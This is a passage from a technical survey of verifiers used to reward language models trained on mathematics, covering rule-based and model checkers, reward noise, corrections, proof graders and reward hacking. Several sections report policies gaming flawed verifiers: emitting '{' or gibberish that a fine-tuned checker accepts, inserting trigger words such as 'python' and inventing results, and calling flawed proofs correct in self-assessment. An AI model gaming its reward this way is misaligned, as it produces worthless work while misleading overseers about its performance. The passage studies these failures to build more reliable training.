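Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that uses a model to check only the answers the rules reject. With a general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters, recall on the DeepScaleR problems rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 0.5% to 1.4%. Used alone, the same model had a recall of only 77% because it misjudged many simple comparisons.

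Other developers have trained models for this task. TinyV, which Gupta and Joshi describe, also consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only after a rule-based check rejects an answer. Its developers examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. The xVerify models, which have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, output a verdict without first writing out any reasoning.

Verifiers with specialised training can still be unreliable on mathematics. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label a reasoning model's answers to 3,989 advanced questions in four sciences. Given the full solutions, the specialised xVerify models were right in about 95% to 96% of chemistry cases but only 79% to 83% of mathematics cases. With room to reason, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B was right in 85% of mathematics cases, but the larger Qwen3-32B was right in only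 75%. All the models used xVerify's prompt, which may have put the general-purpose ones at a disadvantage.

### When the verifier supplies the reward

Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, with a different verifier in each run. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run. The first two columns of scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. General-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to compare answers.

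| Source of reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then a general-purpose 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Math-Verify, then the team's fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

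The general-purpose model added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR but increased training time by 25.7%. Using a model helped most on the science questions, where Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers.

The last row shows why accuracy on fixed answers is not enough for choosing a verifier. The team fine-tuned the general-purpose model on about 20,000 examples of verification that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, this raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But when the team used it as the verifier to train a policy on DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or long gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

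The rules in the hybrid gave no protection, because an answer earns the reward if either the rules or the model accepts it. Math-Verify correctly rejected the "{", but the model then accepted it.

The same thing happened on the other two datasets, after about 400 and 200 steps. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, however, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the general-purpose model. This run shows that training a verifier on labelled comparisons needn't make it exploitable, but one run doesn't establish that xVerify is safe with a stronger policy.

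### Equations, matrices and other complex answers

The choice of verifier matters more when the answers are complex, as they are in the Principia Collection. To find out which verifiers could judge such answers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people decide which was right. Of the 168 cases where two annotators agreed, o3 was right in 94% and Math-Verify in the other 6%.

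The sample contains only disagreements, so the 6% doesn't measure Math-Verify's general accuracy. But 88 of the 93 answers that Math-Verify accepted in this sample were wrong, a kind of error that was rare in the other studies. The belief that rules almost never accept a wrong answer comes from tests on short answers. It may not hold for long expressions, where a checker can misread part of the answer.

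The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with three verifiers. The scores are averages over benchmarks with several types of answer, and the model scored 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

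On DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, the choice of verifier changed results by less than 2 points. On Principia it changed them by 22 points, and training with general-verifier left the model worse than before. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do great damage. But general-verifier was wrong on 17% of these cases, which is more than a slight imperfection, and the policy may have learned to exploit some of its errors. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage, because the team had used it to produce the key and to judge which of its own answers agreed.

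### Why better verifiers often add little

On ordinary mathematics problems, much more accurate verifiers have brought only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%.

One reason is that the rules already handle most answers. In the DeepScaleR test, Math-Verify rejected only 6.5% of correct answers, and the general-purpose model accepted about half of those. If false positives are negligible, this raises J from about 0.94 to 0.97 and strengthens the signal by about 3.5%.

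A gain of 2.3 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in J. The likely explanation is that false negatives cluster. If a checker can't parse the form of answer that a problem calls for, it rejects all eight solutions and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A model that can parse these answers makes the whole problem usable again. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within a group of eight, although shared difficulty may account for part of it.

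The policy can also learn to avoid false negatives on its own. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. In another experiment, a policy switched to Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. Once the policy writes in the accepted form, a more tolerant verifier helps less.

Extra false positives can cancel the benefit of higher recall. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives an example from code training, in which a language model predicted whether programs would pass their tests. Both the smaller and the larger verifier recognised over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The policy's best score was 0.704 with the smaller verifier, 0.871 with the larger one and 0.900 with the real tests. These are single runs, and the verifiers differed in other ways too.

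### Flipping rewards at random

Real verifiers make several kinds of error at once, so researchers have also added errors artificially, turning some 1s into 0s and some 0s into 1s. If they flip a fraction p of the rewards, FPR and FNR both equal p, and J is 1 − 2p. Learning should then slow as p rises and stop when p reaches 50%.

| Policy and task | What flips | J | Score with flips | Score without |
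|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions | 0.4 | collapsed | – |
| Qwen3-8B, short programs | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B, short programs | 10% of single solutions | 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| GLM4-9B, short programs | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| GLM4-9B, short programs | 10% of single solutions | 0.8 | 0.866 | 0.905 |

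The mathematics results come from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, and the programming results come from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The Qwen result on MATH-500 fits the prediction well. The policy started at 4.8% accuracy, and a signal at a fifth of its normal strength still produced most of the improvement seen at full strength. When half the rewards were flipped, the policy learned nothing, as predicted.

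J doesn't explain Llama's collapse, since a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. J describes the verifier but not the policy, the optimiser or the length of training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test improved the noisy run by about 6 points. The type of error can matter too. With J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

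J also doesn't explain why flipping single solutions does more harm than flipping whole groups, since it is 0.8 in both cases. The difference arises because GRPO compares solutions within a group. If all the rewards in a group flip, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. With two correct solutions out of eight, the correct ones get +1.73 nine times out of ten and −1.73 one time in ten, which averages +1.39, or 80% of the clean value. In general, flipping whole groups with probability p changes an advantage A to (1 − 2p)A on average.

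When all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, flipping the whole group's rewards gives every solution a 1. The rewards are still identical, so the policy learns nothing from them. If each reward flips separately with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong solution is rewarded and a 38% chance that exactly one is, in which case that solution gets an advantage of +2.65. Each of the eight is equally likely to be the one rewarded, so the effects cancel out in the long run, but they add noise to each update. The same happens on easy problems when a single correct solution gets a 0.

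The same reasoning applies when the two error rates differ. If the verifier from the first section, with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, makes each kind of error on a whole group at once, the advantages are unchanged 85.5% of the time, change sign 0.5% of the time and are zero the other 14%, because all the rewards become equal. The average is 85% of the clean signal, which again equals J.

With 20% whole-group flips, Qwen3-8B's average score late in training was still within one point of the clean run, and with 30% it was about two points lower. However, the test had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. Training also still accurately penalized the policy for failing to present its program in the required format, so part of its improvement may have been in formatting.

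These flips are also milder than the recurring errors of a fixed checker, because the experimenters made a new random draw each time a problem came up. A problem that got the wrong reward in one round would probably get the right one in the next.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo their effect. The *backward correction* rescales the rewards so that correct solutions again earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0:

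corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, an accepted solution gets a reward of 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and a rejected one gets −0.06. The average reward for a correct solution is then 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06, or about 1. The correction becomes noisy when J is small. With 40% of rewards flipped, an accepted solution gets +3 and a rejected one gets −2, so individual verdicts have large and often misleading effects.

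GRPO would cancel this correction if the trainer applied it directly to the rewards, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch. The published methods therefore apply their corrections after this normalization.

A *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, which suits rule-based checkers because they err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. According to Gupta and Joshi, in a test with added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the method scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the corrections in that paper gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based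 reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models, after estimating their error rates from labelled examples.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. But in Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default configuration rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets and none of the unreduced fractions, so a single average rate would correct too little for sets and too much for fractions. A correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment with wrong keys because the same assumption didn't hold.

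The problem is worse when the policy can trigger a false positive. The backward correction gives an accepted solution a reward of 1.12 whether it contains a correct answer or only a "{". Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors.

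## Training a model to grade proofs

An answer key can't show whether a proof is correct. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for all polynomials that turn every repunit (1, 11, 111 and so on) into a repunit. A model gave the right family of polynomials, said that they work, and asserted without argument that there are no others. An answer checker would accept this solution even though half of the proof is missing.

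Comparing the proof with a stored one is not enough either. Most theorems have many valid proofs, and a wrong proof can follow the stored one closely except for one bad line. Open problems have no stored proof, and formal proof checkers can't process ordinary prose. Developers have therefore trained models to judge prose proofs.

### From ranking answers to writing reviews

Learned verifiers predate RLVR. In 2021 the GSM8K team trained one to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, using solutions whose final answers the team had checked against the answer key. At test time the policy generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier selected the one it scored highest.

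*Outcome supervision* gives one label to the whole solution, while *process supervision* labels each step. The 2022 study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* found that both methods produced similar numbers of wrong final answers, but that getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated such feedback. A year later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* trained a process reward model on about 800,000 steps labelled by people. The model picked correct solutions to problems from the MATH dataset more often than one trained on outcomes.

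Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later developers automated it. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model complete the solution several times from each step and scores the step by how often these attempts reach the right answer. But this method needs an answer key, so it doesn't work for proofs.

Scoring steps separately is also awkward for long arguments. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first error in a model's proof may be easy to repair, with the fatal error further down. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports that accepting a proof only if a model approved every step raised precision but made the model reject far more valid proofs. Small error rates add up, so a verifier that wrongly faults 2% of sound steps will reject about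 a third of valid 20-step proofs.

Most newer graders read the whole proof, write out an analysis, and then give a verdict. Earlier graders produced only a number. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that graders that write out their reasoning have outperformed the earlier ones.

### DeepSeek's grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a grader and a prover together. (This is a different team from the *Spurious Rewards* team.) The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiads and problems that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors.

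Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0. A proof that relied on a result from the literature without proving it could not get a 1.

The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. For each proof it wrote a summary of the problems it found and gave a score s′, which the trainer compared with the expert's score s:

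score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The trainer multiplied this reward by a format reward, which was 0 if the response lacked the required phrases or a boxed score. Near misses earn partial credit, so a verifier can earn more on average by answering 0.5 when the correct score is uncertain. If a proof has a 45% chance of deserving 1, a 45% chance of deserving 0 and a 10% chance of deserving 0.5, answering 0.5 earns 0.55 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.50.

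A more serious weakness is that this reward does not depend on the content of the analysis. For example, an expert might give a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error but also gives the proof 0, because it objects to a sound step, still gets the full reward. Training therefore does not penalize invented objections, which are useless to a prover trying to repair its proof.

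### Grading the grader

DeepSeek's remedy was *meta-verification*, in which a second judgment covers the analysis itself. Experts scored the verifier's analyses on whether the problems they described were real and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these expert scores and added its verdict to the verifier's reward:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's score

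Because the reward terms are multiplied, the verifier now earns nothing for a correct score if it invents an objection and the meta-verifier rejects that objection. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier that measured that improvement was also used to train the verifier, so part of the gain may reflect what the meta-verifier tends to accept. Expert scores for the new analyses would be stronger evidence.

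### Rewarding honest self-assessment

At first, the policy's reward was simply the verifier's score for its proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

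The self-assessment score is (1 − |s′ − s|) times the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment, where s′ is the score the policy gives its own proof and s is the score the verifier gives it. A response in the wrong format gets 0. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
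| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy gets some reward for labelling a failed proof as wrong but much more for fixing it, so it benefits from looking for errors and repairing them before it finishes. However, the reward measures agreement with the verifier, so the policy can get the full 1.00 for a wrong proof if the verifier accepts it and the policy also labels it correct.

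The self-assessment term may not be essential. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its training largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but set the weights to 1 and 0, removing the self-assessment term from the reward. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold, using separate model calls for verification.

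### Labels without experts

As the policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority of these checks must confirm the problem.
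3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that appeared, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or the team discards them.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. The team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

The method works well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of catching an error, at least one of 16 will catch it 97% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect the error, more analyses won't help. The wrong proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on that label.

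### Who scored the results

The results for the finished model come from two kinds of judge.

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Higher average scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Scores rose with repeated self-revision | DeepSeek's own verifier |
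| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Human experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Human experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Human experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Human experts |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's policy was trained to score well with a verifier of this kind and the other models weren't. The expert scores are much stronger evidence, although they measure the whole system with a very large search. For each contest problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were up. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, which suggests that unanimous approval was some indication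 of a correct proof on these contests.

### Training on yes-or-no verdicts

Yang and colleagues, whose paper was originally titled *Proof-RM*, used a simpler reward, which is 1 if the verifier's final yes-or-no verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Three models together judged each candidate proof five times, and the team kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model, and the team dropped all proofs from combinations that failed. This process took less than 100 hours of expert time, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand, and produced most of a training set of about 21,000 proofs. In the combinations that passed, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time. But requiring agreement probably removes many of the hardest cases, as with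 DeepMath's answer key.

The yes-or-no reward made training unstable. A verifier that guesses at random is right about half the time, so early training often reinforces bad reasoning. Response length adds to the problem, because an untrained verifier briefly accepts most proofs, while a good rejection is longer because it has to locate the error. Standard GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a 200-token acceptance has ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token rejection. With this weighting, the verifier's analyses shrank to almost nothing while the reward still looked good.

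Giving every token equal weight, as DAPO does, caused the opposite failure. The analyses became long and repetitive because longer responses had more influence. The team settled on a blend of 60% of the first weighting and 40% of the second.

Their other remedy was a *fluency judge*, a language model that looks for loops, garbled text and abrupt, unsupported verdicts. Responses with these faults get no reward, even if the verdict is right. The judge flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of responses in one sample, but runs that collapsed often degraded severely within 5 to 10 steps of the first faulty response. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the fluency judge doesn't assess the mathematics, so a well-written but invented objection still gets the full reward.

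Training raised the 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that had supplied the verifier's training labels, scored 74.5%. Much of the remaining error comes from accepting invalid proofs. The 8-billion-parameter version graded 76.8% of all the proofs correctly, but a breakdown by type of error implies that it caught only about 57% of the invalid ones.

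### Did the verifier learn mathematics?

One verifier can be more accurate than another without following the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of model-written proofs with human labels. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three dashes in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write correct proofs more often, use dashes to separate sections.

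A verifier trained on this corpus could learn such shortcuts, so the team added a second test. They took 19 hard competition problems with integer answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so a verifier that checks the mathematics should rarely accept one.

They then trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the corpus, again with a yes-or-no reward. On 204 proofs from recent competitions, the verifier's precision rose from 23% to 54%. On the final-answer solutions, precision rose only from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. Accepting these solutions at random would give 50%. The share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%.

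Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mostly became stricter and learned to spot stylistic faults, such as missing justifications. Some of the additional rejections may have been correct, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but that doesn't explain why the verifier kept accepting so many solutions with wrong answers. A stricter prompt also gave the untrained model a precision of 58% on the competition proofs, so training achieved little there beyond what better instructions could. However, the second test has only 19 problems, and a larger or more varied training set might have produced a different result.

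### Agreement with human graders

Newer studies compare model graders with human graders on proofs of different levels. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded 65 answers and then settled their differences. The paper reports that the best models' grades matched the settled grades at least as well as the two experts' original grades had matched each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because settled grades contain less random error than one person's.

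Olympiad proofs are harder to grade. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave five models a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders. The models agreed with the human graders on 80% to 88% of 200 proofs, while failing every proof would have given 72% agreement. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost $0.0016 per proof instead of $0.16. In the full set of 1,000 proofs, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap models all passed.

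Exact marks are a more demanding test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises large differences most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts scored 0.76 with each other. Models scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. The set has only 48 solutions, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make.

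Averaging several gradings brings a model's marks closer to human marks. On 90 human-graded proofs, *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) found a correlation with human marks of 0.56 for one grading by a Nemotron model and 0.73 for the mean of five. Combining different models raised it above 0.8. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the gradings share. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model graders give inflated marks to university-level proofs, and that favouring proofs from their own model family explained little of the inflation.

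Marking schemes can help, so some developers write them for the training problems. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write a seven-point scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. A 20-billion-parameter model then used the schemes to grade proofs from a 4-billion-parameter policy. After training, the policy scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could reason for up to two million tokens per problem. This approach shares a limitation with answer keys, because someone must have solved each problem first.

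### Is judging easier than solving?

A learned verifier is most useful if it can recognise correct proofs that the policy can't yet write reliably. This is plausible because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can quickly check a factorisation by multiplying two large primes, but finding those primes from their product can be infeasible.

The evidence that models can grade proofs is strongest when someone has narrowed the task. Grayzel's cheap models kept up with much more expensive ones when they had a reference solution. Kong and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to compare graders' analyses with an expert's notes on the same proof, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. But the same model does badly when it has to find the errors itself, as the table shows. The table covers models of mid-2026 and 888 university-level proofs that experts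 had labelled. Its first column of scores is for writing undergraduate-level proofs, and J is the measure of verifier quality introduced earlier.

| Model | Proof-writing score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 79% | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96% | 62% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78% | 29% | 0.49 |
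| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 83% | 33% | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 95% | 61% | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores almost three times as high as GPT-OSS-120B at writing proofs but is no better at judging them. The benchmark is deliberately hard because it was built from proofs on which repeated automatic judgments had disagreed. Models would probably accept a smaller share of bad proofs if the proofs were sampled at random.

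Training can improve on such results. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, rewarding it for matching the expert's analysis as well as the verdict. When it judged each proof eight times and accepted only those approved all eight times, it reached a balanced score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5. The training and held-out proofs were for problems in the same benchmark, so the verifier might do worse on new problems.

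Zhou and colleagues tested 15 older models as verifiers on problems with known answers and found that they recognised fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder. Their ability to detect wrong solutions depended more on which model had written them, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. Models that could solve more problems were generally better verifiers, but this made little difference on the easiest problems. These tests used final answers, not proofs. If the same pattern holds for proofs, a fixed verifier's false-positive rate will rise as the policy improves, even without reward hacking.

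A verifier can accept flawed proofs even from a weaker model. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not fix this, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgments.

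Moshkov and colleagues tried a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if 16 judgments from two models all gave it full marks. On 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. A single, more lenient model, whose eight judgments all had to agree, accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of the correct ones. The labels "correct" and "wrong" came from a jury of three other models, so these rates measure agreement between models, not agreement with people.

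The strict panel has a lower J than the lenient model, 0.18 against 0.46, so its signal is weaker on average. But on problems that a policy solves 2% of the time, about one in four of the proofs the strict panel accepts would be correct, compared with one in twenty for the lenient model. The team preferred the strict panel for the IMO search, which could revise a rejected proof.

Even unanimous judgments can be wrong. In this test, the panel accepted one proof whose claimed optimum is refuted by an explicit counterexample, and all 24 judgments from NVIDIA's three models had given that proof full marks. At the IMO itself, the system's own verifier and the outside jury each put its total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from the two problems on which the official graders had awarded one point each.

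## How training exploits a learned verifier, and what limits it

Training shifts the policy toward solutions the verifier accepts, so a verifier mistake that affects one solution in a thousand at the start can affect most of them a few hundred steps later. The reward then keeps rising while the policy solves the same number of problems or fewer, which is called *reward hacking*.

### How an exploit spreads

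Exploitation usually starts by chance, when one of thousands of sampled solutions has no valid answer but the verifier accepts it. On a hard problem, it may be the only accepted solution in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage, and the next update makes similar outputs slightly more common. The verifier accepts many of those too, so later updates make them more common still.

Suppose genuine attempts at some hard problems succeed 20% of the time, while the verifier wrongly accepts 60% of nearly empty outputs. The nearly empty outputs start at 1% of the total, and each round of training reproduces the two kinds of output in proportion to the rewards they earned. The odds of a nearly empty output then triple every round, because 0.6/0.2 is 3, and the share of such outputs goes from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88%. Over six rounds, the average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.55, while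 the share of correct answers falls from 20% to 2%.

The exploit spreads as long as the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. A correct solution gets the reward every time, but the policy can't produce only correct solutions. Training can make genuine attempts more or less common, and four in five of them fail. The calculation ignores that genuine attempts also get better with training, and in practice a lot depends on whether they improve faster than the exploit spreads.

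The general problem predates RLVR. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The decline can be much more abrupt with yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics than with the continuous scores for general text used in that study.

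### Planting flaws in a perfect checker

The flaws of a real verifier are mostly unknown, so it is hard to say why one flaw ruined a training run and another didn't. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore added known flaws to a checker that made no mistakes. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs the checker also accepted any output that contained a certain word, whatever the answer. The table shows true accuracy after 500 steps.

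| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so rewarding "python" destroyed an ability they already had, while rewarding "Certainly" only limited how much they improved.

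The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Policies that used "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the arithmetic, usually correctly. Policies that used "python" wrote a short program and, because they couldn't run it, made up the output. In one example the right answer was 79.637 and the invented one was about −33.05. In both cases the checker ended up accepting almost everything. Learning stops when the checker gives the same verdict on every answer in each group, which leaves accuracy at whatever level the new habit produces.

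### Why some triggers take over and others go unused

To see what decides the outcome, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Before training they measured how often each phrase appeared and its *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier, so it is positive if those outputs are right more often than others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

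| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was twice as common as the other. Training on the more common phrase produced a model that repeated the instructions in its prompt and never answered. When trained on the rarer phrase, the model learned to do the sums and didn't use the phrase, so the flaw had no visible effect.

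This is a little surprising, since an output with the trigger always gets the reward. The likely explanation is that the trigger's advantage shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate. When the policy is right 20% of the time, the average reward is around 0.2, so an output with the trigger earns 0.8 more than average. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, the difference is only 0.1. A common trigger phrase can come to dominate the policy's outputs before the advantage disappears, but a rare one may not.

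Conditional advantage matters because the checker also rewards correct solutions whether or not they contain the trigger. As the policy learns the task, the trigger becomes more common if correct solutions tend to contain it and rarer if they tend to lack it. "Add the first" spread despite being rare because correct solutions tended to contain it.

Triggers that work only some of the time fit the same account, since a trick that works half the time earns less reward than genuine attempts once those succeed more than half the time. When the checker accepted "python" outputs 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the flaw at all.

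Whether training exploits a flaw in the verifier also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already tuned to follow instructions never produced the word "python", so the flaw that ruined the other models did not affect it.

None of this shows up in an error rate measured before training. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and cut its tolerance in half, so that the only wrong answers it accepted were slightly too high or, in another version, slightly too low. The checker now made fewer mistakes and scored better on J, the measure of verifier quality used earlier, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially with OLMo. Errors in both directions roughly cancel, while errors in one direction teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

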